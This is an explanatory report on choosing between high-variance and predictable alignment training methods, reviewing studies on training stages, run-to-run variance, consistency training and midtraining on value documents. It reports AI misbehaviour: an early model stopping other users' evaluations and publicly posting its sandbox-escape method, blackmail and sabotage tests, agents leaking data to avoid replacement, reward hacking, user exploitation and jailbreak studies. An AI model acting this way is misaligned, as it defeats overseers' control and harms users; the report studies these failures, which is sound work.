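# Choosing between high-variance and predictable alignment training methods as AI systems scale

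## The choice developers face

Developers use alignment training to try to make an AI model behave as they intend and accept human oversight. Most of this work concerns large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and now also operate software for users. Developers have a growing number of methods, which vary in strength and reliability. Some have nearly eliminated a kind of misbehaviour in one model but barely reduced it in another, while others bring smaller but more consistent improvements across models. A developer preparing a larger model has to decide how much to rely on each method before seeing how that model turns out.

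A training method is high-variance if its effect on safety differs widely between training runs, model sizes, training set-ups or kinds of misbehaviour, and predictable if its effect stays close to what earlier trials led developers to expect. Developers can combine the two kinds. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of alignment training at the AI company Anthropic, reports that the gains from several quite different methods added up. Developers still have to decide whether to include a high-variance method, because a method that backfires can still spoil the finished model.

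### Where alignment enters training

Training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective as maximising the sum of log P(next token | all the tokens before it) over a large and varied body of writing. The model learns language and many facts this way. But the formula doesn't include what a user wants or what a developer forbids, so a freshly pretrained model may continue a blackmail letter as fluently as a recipe. Developers influence this stage mainly by choosing the text. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence on filtering that text. Filtering may leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific and engineering matters, but it seems to do less against simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

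Midtraining comes next in pipelines that include it. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes it as a stage that researchers have only recently begun to treat as distinct, with intermediate compute and data demands. Usage of the term is not settled, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts it as a later part of pretraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a pretrained model, generally before the later stages, on pretraining-style documents with alignment-relevant content. These documents read like ordinary articles or stories rather than conversations with an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues used AI-written texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the values and character it wants Claude models to have, along with fiction in which AI systems behave admirably.

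In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. It still learns to predict tokens, as in pretraining, but now only the tokens of a response, given the prompt. The main change is in the training data. Developers write or select responses that show the conduct they want, so the quality of those responses limits what the model can learn from them. One of the datasets Kutasov and colleagues built consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice.

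In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output or a series of actions, a person or an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can reward a model for declining a dangerous request or for admitting that it failed at a task. They also use the same stage to teach mathematics, programming and tool use, so the model is rewarded both for good conduct and for completing tasks. A faulty reward of either kind can train the wrong behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

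Practitioners usually group supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follows this division, describing pretraining and then post-training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution. The company saves snapshots of the model during training and tests several of them, so it can look for problems before a run ends. But each stage can alter what an earlier one instilled, so a developer who uses a method in midtraining learns its effect on the finished model only after the later stages have run.

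### Average, spread and forecastability

To compare methods, developers need a measure. The misbehaviour rate is the share of test episodes in which a model does the harmful or forbidden thing under study. A method's safety effect is the change it makes to that rate:

safety effect = misbehaviour rate without the method − misbehaviour rate with it

To measure a training step's safety effect, developers should train a comparison model that skips only that step. For instance, Kutasov and colleagues tested a Claude model in scenarios that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up similar opportunities. The misbehaviour rate fell from 22% to 15%, a safety effect of 7 percentage points.

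A measured rate of misbehavior depends on the test as well as the model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the model reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A large measured effect can therefore be narrow, and the tests that matter most are those the training did not imitate.

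Even if a developer measures a method's effect accurately in one training run, the effect may differ in the next. As an invented example, suppose that a model with no alignment training misbehaves in 20% of test episodes, and that a developer can apply one of two methods.

| Method | Probability of this outcome | Misbehaviour rate | Safety effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 | 20% | none |
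| Predictable method | 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| High-variance method, good outcome | 0.7 | 2% | 18 points |
| High-variance method, bad outcome | 0.3 | 25% | −5 points |

The high-variance method has a lower expected misbehaviour rate, at 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 25% = 8.9%, against 10% for the predictable method. Its average safety effect is 11.1 points. But a developer who trains one model gets a rate of either 2% or 25%, and 25% is worse than no treatment.

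Spread is how far the results of separate runs lie from their average. One common measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. In the example, it is zero for the predictable method and about 10.5 points for the high-variance one, nearly as large as the average effect.

Forecastability is separate from variance and concerns how well completed trials predict a method's effect in the next model the developer trains. The high-variance method in the example is forecastable if the odds of 0.7 and 0.3 also hold for the next model, because the developer then knows the odds, though not which outcome will occur. Another method could bring the rate to 10% in each of fifty small models but to a quite different figure in a large one. This method would show no variance at small scale, and running more small trials would not reveal the problem.

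Something similar happens with capabilities. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training innovations that help little or even hurt when used with small amounts of computation, but help more as computation increases. In an example with made-up numbers, one such design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. This is only an analogy for alignment, and a fairly optimistic one, because an alignment method whose effect depends on scale could just as well become less effective in larger runs.

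Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. This measure does not account for reinforcement learning, where much of the training in honesty and harmlessness happens. There is less evidence for forecasting the results of alignment methods. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every production model they applied their techniques to, from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

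Developers can therefore call a method predictable only for the model sizes and test conditions they have tried. If its effect then changes with model size, the method was high-variance in the wider sense all along, and the small trials could not show it.

### Why scale sharpens the choice

Developers do many small training runs but few full-sized ones. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research. Final runs also made up a small share of spending at two Chinese developers, roughly 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

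The sums have since grown. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals don't show what a single run costs, but they suggest why few developers would repeat a frontier run just to see how much the result varies. In the invented example, a developer who could afford many full runs might train several models with the high-variance method, test them all and keep one at 2%. A developer with only one run could get any result in the range. Repeating a short fine-tuning step costs far less than repeating pretraining, so the problem is worst for methods that are applied early in training or need long reinforcement learning runs.

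Errors also tend to do more harm in more capable models. In its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model its best-aligned by a significant margin, but also thought it likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs. A more capable model can cause greater damage when it acts badly. It often solves problems in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow, which makes casual oversight more difficult. People also have a reason to watch it less closely, because it is useful when left alone.

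During internal use, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation on a shared server, and the model stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, an early version escaped a restricted computer, as instructed, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Yet in every test that isolated the models' propensities, these early versions looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, a less capable predecessor. Anthropic attributed the added risk mainly to greater capability and the new uses it allowed, and admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed the models internally.

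Both findings can hold at once. Expected harm is roughly the misbehaviour rate times the number of occasions for misbehaviour times the harm done on each. If training halves the rate but the number of occasions and the harm per occasion both double, expected harm still doubles.

Higher stakes do not automatically favour the predictable method. They make the 25% outcome in the example more alarming, but they also make a guaranteed 10% harder to accept. If a model were so capable that any rate above 5% was intolerable, the predictable method would always fail, while the high-variance method would succeed seven times in ten. The developer's remaining option would be to hold off. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence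 from smaller ones.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

In the invented example, the developer knows the odds, which real developers seldom do. Decision theorists call a situation "risk" when its outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Averages are meaningful in such situations, and people can sensibly debate how much extra spread to accept for a better average.

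*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the American policy research institute RAND, applies the term "deep uncertainty" to a harder condition, in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which probabilities to assign, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and choosing an alignment method plausibly involves all three. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why training on documents about the constitution works better than training on the same content in conversational form. A probability such as 0.7 would have to come from earlier and mostly smaller models, and whether it carries over to new ones is in dispute. People also disagree about values, such as how much usefulness to give up for a lower chance of a rare but severe failure.

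Policy analysts developed Robust Decision Making for such conditions. Its aim is to use computation to reach better decisions without first making better predictions (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). Analysts test candidate strategies against many plausible futures and look for the conditions under which each does badly. They tend to prefer a strategy that performs acceptably across the range over one that is best under a single forecast. Real options, an idea from economics, extend the theory of financial options to investment. A firm that owns the rights to a copper deposit can wait to see how the price of copper changes before it digs, and being able to wait is itself valuable. For a developer, the equivalent might be the ability to try a method on a smaller model first, or to abandon it partway.

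Robust Decision Making is widely used in climate and disaster planning, but Ziosi and colleagues consider the suitability of such decision techniques largely untested for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Applying Robust Decision Making and real options to the choice between alignment training methods is largely this report's own reasoning.

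## Why the same training method gives different results

Suppose a developer trains two models with the same method and finds that one misbehaves in 5% of test episodes and the other in 12%. The method may have worked better in one run than in the other, or the models may be equally safe and the gap may be noise in the test. If the difference is real, it may come from chance events in training or from something the developer changed between the runs, such as the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Training more models helps with only some of these problems.

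### Noise in the measurement

A language model usually chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely token.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested whether models respond consistently to the same harmful request. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) at each of four temperatures. Another model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Larsen did not retrain the models between attempts, so none of this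 variation came from training.

These figures count a change from a refusal to a hedged, partial answer as a flip. With only two labels, the average across the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Larsen also found that the labelling model sometimes gave different labels to word-for-word identical answers to the same request. This accounted for at least 9 of the 81 flips that Qwen 2.5 7B showed at temperature zero.

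More samples reduce this noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of requests, while the majority of ten responses matched it for 97.8%. Misbehaviour rates also become more precise with more testing. If the true rate is p and a developer measures it on n independent episodes, the standard error, or typical size of the measurement error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

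At a true rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is 4 percentage points with 100 episodes and about 1.3 points with 1,000. A developer can therefore reduce this noise as far as the testing budget allows by running more episodes, without retraining the model.

### The fine-tuning seed

When a developer fine-tunes a model, the random seed determines things like the order of the training examples, which developers don't normally expect to matter much. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general-purpose datasets with no safety-related questions. They repeated each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, keeping all other settings the same. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests and recorded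 the share it fulfilled.

In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap is probably measurement noise, because when the temperature is above zero, randomness in answering adds to the randomness in training. Fraser and colleagues measured this noise separately by testing the same model five times, and found that results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

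The fine-tuning was meant to be harmless and made the models less safe as a side effect; it was not alignment training. Still, the result suggests that when two alignment methods are compared using one run of each, a gap of a few points could come from the seed.

Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, whichever random seed the researchers used. When they fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness ended up much lower than with the human-written answers. So the content of the data, or perhaps its format, seems to have caused most of the damage, and the seed affected how severe it was.

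### The pretraining run

Developers seldom repeat pretraining, so they rarely find out how much a model's safety depends on the particular run that produced it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, could study this because another project had released small models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets, with the three differing only in their seed. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 models.

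They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful requests past a model's safety training. This gave each model a profile of its weak points, made up of its failure rate on each prompt. The researchers compared these profiles using correlation, which is 1 when two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no such relationship. They also corrected for the noise from collecting only 20 responses per prompt.

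| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training on one pretrained model hardly changed which prompts worked, but repeating the pretraining changed it a good deal. Changing the data as well made only a small further difference. These three effects ranked in the same order for all 25 data collections. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between shared and separate runs in models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when they replaced the safety data with other public data.

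Reusing the seed did not make the models much more alike. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. Models from each rerun correlated with those from the original run and the other rerun at an average of 0.844, only slightly above the figure for separate seeds. Graphics processors don't do arithmetic in exactly the same way every time, and over a long run the tiny differences are apparently enough to produce a model with different weak points.

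The pretraining data mattered more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in average failure rates to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety training. These shares are rough, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the data, 16% to 59% for the run and 11% to 37% for the order. Still, comparing one model from each of two data collections ranked the collections in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each.

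The same problem affects people who test a model by attacking it. Some of the prompts came from a set of 91 reusable attack templates. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. A developer who patches the most effective attack on the current model may find that a different one works best on the next, even if the recipe hasn't changed.

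Developers can afford to repeat safety training several times on one pretrained model, and the results will probably look very stable. But that stability partly depends on the pretrained model, and the next one may have other weaknesses, so these repeated runs are not enough to show that the method is predictable.

The evidence is limited to one family of models, none larger than 1 billion parameters, and to safety training without reinforcement learning. The automated judge also missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 52.8%, while an audit against human labels suggested 27.8%. When the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, models from the same run were still more alike, so the judge's errors probably don't explain the main result.

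### How reinforcement learning amplifies small differences

Reinforcement learning can turn a small initial difference into a large one, because a model learns only from what it tries. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model that has just three possible actions. Two of them earn the same high reward and the third earns less. Each action has a score, written θ, which determines its probability:

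probability of action i = e^θᵢ / (sum of e^θ over all the actions)

On average, a training step changes the score of an action in proportion to

(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward)

The second bracket measures how much better the action performs than the model usually does. The probability appears because training rarely reinforces an action the model rarely tries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that actions A and B each earn a reward of 1 and action C earns 0. The model begins by choosing A 12% of the time, B 8% and C 80%, so its average reward is 0.2. The update to A's score is proportional to 0.12 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.096, and the update to B's to 0.08 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.064. A earns the same reward as B but gets a larger update, so the model becomes even more likely to choose A at the next step. Geodesic gives a proof that the ratio between two such actions keeps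 growing under idealised, continuous training. The action that started ahead eventually dominates.

Real training samples a limited number of attempts at each step, so chance affects the result. Even if A and B start out exactly equal, one will usually appear more often in the first few samples, and that can be enough to start the same process. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with identical starting points ended with quite different mixtures of the two actions. Larger samples and smaller training steps made the results vary less.

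A model might complete a programming task because it wants to help the user or because it wants a high score, and it gets the same reward either way. Geodesic simulated an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thinking that lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior out-of-distribution (in situations unlike the training examples). Runs that began with different proportions of the two patterns had identical performance curves during training and differed only on the out-of-distribution test. If something like this happens in language models, a developer could not tell a good run from a bad one by watching the reward.

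Luck matters less when one behaviour earns more reward than another. In another version of the toy model, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, while a hack always gets full marks. A model that starts with a low probability of hacking first learns to do the tasks honestly. With enough further training it switches to the hack, which earns more reward, so a good starting point only delays the hacking. In *Physics of RL*, a separate toy analysis, reasoning about how to obtain reward can also start out very rare and still take over, provided the training tasks are diverse enough.

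Geodesic says its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. There is some evidence from real training that reinforcement learning concentrates on early successes. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training on mathematics problems with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. When a model's few initial successes are concentrated on a few problems, ordinary reinforcement learning collapses towards them. Drawing the training attempts from an altered version of the model can delay or prevent this. The study concerned skill at mathematics, and honesty or obedience may not follow the same course.

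### The training environment

In reinforcement learning, an environment is the set of tasks, instructions and rewards that a model trains on. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether the environment changes which models go wrong. They trained 11 chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in each of three environments, with three seeds for every combination.

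The models talked to simulated users and received a reward based on how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded answers, such as encouragement to drink, that satisfied a short-sighted wish. A model could also please these users in safer ways, such as by asking them questions. The researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated the gameable users than the others, and compared this difference with the model's size.

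In an environment where the model played a therapist, larger models exploited users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited users more when the model was a general-purpose chatbot and users asked whether to take up a harmful habit (+0.81). They also exploited users more when users asked about politics and the model could gain reward by echoing their views (+0.72). The political result is less secure, because it weakens considerably when the researchers leave out individual models.

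Therapy and general advice are similar tasks, so a complete reversal is surprising. To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice environment step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. Explicitly describing the user as vulnerable had a small and unreliable effect. The pattern came close to that of the therapy environment only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style between gameable and other users. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that care is needed, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's desire for validation.

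The effect of model size reversed in these experiments. The researchers isolated the effect of earlier safety training only in the therapy environment, where two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users far more than their safety-trained versions did. It remains unknown whether the same training would help, do nothing or backfire in the other two environments.

Exploitation in the models' first responses did not predict exploitation after training well, and neither did most of the safety benchmarks the researchers examined. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no sign of exploitation for the first half of its training in the therapy environment, then changed sharply and ended up worse than the two smallest models in its family.

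### The kind of misbehaviour

A method can also work well against one fault and make another worse. The clearest evidence is *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to related prompts or across repeated attempts. The model supplies its own training targets, which saves people the work of writing correct answers, but it may learn to be consistently wrong.

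Africa and Mani tested seven such methods. In five, the model generates its own new training answers, for example by revising a draft or choosing the answer it is most confident in. The other two use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a cue that tends to bias the answer. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) trains the model to give the same output to both prompts. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains the model's internal activity on the biased prompt to match its activity on the plain one.

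The researchers applied the methods to model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They built these from seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using four faults:

- Reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad conduct (here, risky financial advice) makes a model behave badly much more widely.
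- Sycophancy, which in this study meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.
- A spurious correlation, where the model rated restaurant reviews as positive because they mentioned the ambience.

Results varied so much that the standard deviation of the effects often exceeded their average. Africa and Mani therefore relied mainly on the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell. The table gives that share for all seven methods together and for ACT and BCT separately, with the average change in the misbehaviour rate in brackets. A negative change is an improvement.

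| Fault | All seven methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 runs | 100% (−55.2 points) | 95% (−48.5 points) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 runs | 95% (−17.2 points) | 95% (−17.5 points) |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 runs | 30% (+9.5 points) | 70% (−13.2 points) |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 runs | 10% (+18.8 points) | 35% (+10.0 points) |

Africa and Mani count 602 runs, but these totals add up to 682. The difference seems to come from ACT and BCT, which had 20 runs for each fault, or 160 in total, but the paper's count includes only 80 of them.

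The combined figure for reward hacking is also less encouraging than it looks, because ACT and BCT account for 39 of the 111 successes. The other five methods reduced reward hacking in 72 of 135 runs (53%), not much better than chance.

Even the large gains from ACT and BCT need some caution. In one of the paper's tables, the average score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, is 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Guessing would give 25%. A badly damaged model might stop reward hacking because it can no longer do much. But the paper's capability tables are inconsistent with one another, so this is only a suspicion.

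Africa and Mani had a theory of what would happen. Suppose a method has the model write k answers to a prompt, gives each a score and keeps the highest-scoring one for training. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Then

chance that a random answer is misaligned = average of η(S), where S is the score of one answer

chance that the chosen answer is misaligned = average of η(highest of k scores)

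The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. So if η rises with the score, selection makes misaligned answers more common in the training data, and a larger k makes this worse. If η falls with the score, selection makes them rarer. If η is flat, selection doesn't change how common they are.

In most cases η was nearly flat. For reward hacking in one 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the share of misaligned answers stayed between 47% and 56% from the lowest-scoring tenth to the highest. Yet training still changed the models' behaviour considerably. With Llama 3.1 8B, a method in which the model scores its own answers cut reward hacking by 22 points when there was only one candidate, and therefore no selection, but had no effect with eight candidates. The proposition is mathematically sound, but selection by score can't be the main cause of these effects.

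The researchers think that most of the change comes from training a model on its own new outputs, regardless of which ones are selected. To test this, they trained models on the single likeliest answer to each prompt. This reduced reward hacking in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16 of 20, about as well as most of the more elaborate methods. It left sycophancy almost unchanged on average, while the five answer-generating methods raised it by about 4 points. Selection and revision may therefore have contributed to the rise in sycophancy, though only one of the five methods differed significantly from the simple method in a direct comparison.

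Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that some faults are more stable than others. Sycophantic answers tended to follow one template of validation and praise, whereas reward hacks varied a lot between attempts. Training for consistency would then reduce reward hacking and strengthen sycophancy. This fits the results, but they say they don't yet have a complete account of the causes.

The largest models behaved differently again. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking got worse in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, and emergent misalignment improved in all ten. It would be easy to read too much into this. The ten runs for each fault came from five methods applied to two models, with a single seed. The researchers had also used different training settings to create the faults in the large models, so size was not the only thing that changed. The result is a good reason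 to test at full size, and a poor basis for predicting what happens there. (Midtraining on documents about values has also had different effects at different model sizes.)

### What repeated runs can average out

Developers can deal with some of this variation by repeating their experiments. Suppose they complete R independent runs of a method and test each one on n episodes. If σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_test is the noise in a single test episode, the standard error of the average result is

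√(σ_run² / R + σ_test² / (R × n))

More episodes shrink only the second term, while more runs shrink both. In the earlier invented example, where the standard deviation was 10.5 points, nine runs would reduce the error from run-to-run variation to 3.5 points. Both the seed and the pretraining run cause this kind of variation.

The formula holds only if the runs fail independently. It does not cover shared-cause failures, which hit every run of a recipe for the same reason. In the invented example, the high-variance method had a 30% chance of a bad outcome. If chance decides each run separately, all three runs will turn out badly only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, so training several models and selecting the best can be worthwhile. If the bad outcome instead depends on some unknown fact about the recipe, such as a flaw in the reward, there is a 30% chance that all three fail together.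 In that case, the developer has paid for three runs and learned little more than from one.

ACT's effect on sycophancy looks like a shared-cause failure. It made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs, with five seeds for each of the smaller models. Africa and Mani suggest this happened because ACT and BCT use the model's response to the plain prompt as the standard for its response to the biased prompt. Earlier researchers who had good results against sycophancy started with ordinary models, whose responses to plain prompts were usually fine. These model organisms were already sycophantic, so the standard was often sycophantic too, and a new seed would not correct that. The hack that always earns full marks in Geodesic's toy model is similar, because every run uses the same faulty reward.

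Many real weaknesses probably depend partly on the particular training run and partly on factors that runs share. Chang and colleagues looked at prompts on which a model failed at least nine times in ten. A second model from the same pretraining run failed as reliably on 75.0% of these prompts, compared with 60.9% for a model from a separate run on the same data and 58.7% for models with different pretraining data. The drop from 75.0% to 60.9% shows that some weaknesses are specific to a pretraining run. The remaining overlap may be partly due to the safety training, which was the same for all the models.

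A small spread between runs is therefore weak evidence of safety. A method can fail in nearly the same way every time, and if developers have never tested for that fault, the method will look predictable until it does harm. To find a shared cause, they have to change something the runs have in common, such as the environment, the starting model or the fault they test for. Africa and Mani did this by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, averaging over five methods and five seeds. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the version without instruction training and lowered it by 0.2 points in the version with it. Running more seeds of only the first version would have confirmed the harm but not shown that it depended on the starting model.

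## Midtraining on documents about values: large gains that do not always carry over

Midtraining on documents about values is probably the clearest real example of a high-variance alignment method. In one set of experiments, it helped reduce the rate of harmful actions by AI agents from 68% to 5%. In others, the benefit faded after later training or did not appear on tests that were unlike the documents. The laboratories used different models, documents and tests, so comparing their headline numbers proves little. Several of them also ran more informative comparisons, changing one thing at a time within a single set-up.

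### From a specification to a fine-tuned model

The developer starts by writing a specification, which sets out the values, rules or motives the model should have. It can be as long as Anthropic's constitution or as short as a page of rules. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues wrote a short one for an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Their "Charter" excludes crews that lack the skills a voyage needs or have already made three voyages that week. It then ranks the remaining crews regardless of price, starting with whichever has had the fewest voyages that year. Under a rival specification, "Coin", clerks hire the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, a model should have learned few preferences about it in pretraining.

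Other language models then turn the specification into documents. In this case, one model planned documents across 36 subject areas and 68 formats, from operations manuals to newspaper articles and oral histories. Several others drafted the documents, criticised their own drafts and revised them. A judge model rejected any document that misstated the rules or invented new ones, and automatic checks removed near-duplicates. About four in five documents remained. Roughly half of these worked through a specific case, while the rest only described how clerks do their job and why.

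Developers usually mix these documents with ordinary text like that used in pretraining, which helps keep the model from forgetting what it already knew. Baines and colleagues used equal amounts of each. The model trains on the mixture as it did in pretraining. It still doesn't behave like an assistant afterward, so developers put it through supervised fine-tuning on general conversations. They then train it on examples of the particular conduct they want. Commercial models usually go through long reinforcement learning runs after that.

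### Why documents might settle what examples leave open

Examples of good conduct often fit more than one motive. A model that always refuses to leak company data may have learned to respect confidentiality, or only to refuse requests that look like a test. Both motives produce the same answers in training but could produce different ones later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training a model on documents that explain the reasons for the conduct, before it sees any examples, can determine which motive it learns.

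Li and colleagues illustrate this with conversations they wrote in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable or because it is American. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy went on to favour cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

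Probability theory offers a simple way to picture this. Let A and B be two motives that a model might learn:

odds of A over B after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under A / probability of the examples under B)

If both motives predict the examples equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The outcome then depends on what the model believed beforehand, which midtraining is meant to set. Language models are not ideal reasoners of this kind, so the formula is only a guide. But it suggests that a modest number of examples favouring one motive could overwhelm the effect of the documents, because each example multiplies the odds.

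The cheese result itself is patchy. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment approximately on six open models, with one seed each. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese examples, or simply made it more pro-American or thrifty regardless. For each value they measured the share of answers that expressed it, T, and calculated

interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

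A positive interaction means that documents and examples together did more than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed an interaction of 16 points for pro-American values and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed one of 20 points for affordability and none detectable for pro-American values.

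### The favourable results

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model learns how to behave from descriptions of AI in its training text. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would, for example, help an AI avoid shutdown or gain resources.

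Before any fine-tuning, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%. On 1,503 further questions that had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate on the first set only to 31%. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same set of about two million conversations and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. After this, with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%.

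These are large effects, but the tests were easy for the method. Each question offered two ready-made options in a single turn, and the models were too weak to act as agents and had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on documents about misbehaving AI systems also did not always increase misbehavior. A model trained on them misbehaved slightly more than the ordinary model before fine-tuning, at 51%, but less than the ordinary model after fine-tuning.

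Li and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may soon be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. They had fine-tuned the model only on short conversations, so it had never practised anything like this. However, the specification did explain why fear of termination can distort an AI system's judgement.

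The comparison method was the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, in which a model learns from answers that include written reasoning about the developer's rules. Misbehaviour rates are averages over four training seeds:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

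Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. But the benefit over deliberative alignment was 43 points in one model and only 7 in the other. Baines and colleagues later remeasured the released Qwen3 models and found 10.7% with midtraining and 14.0% without, a gap of about 3 points.

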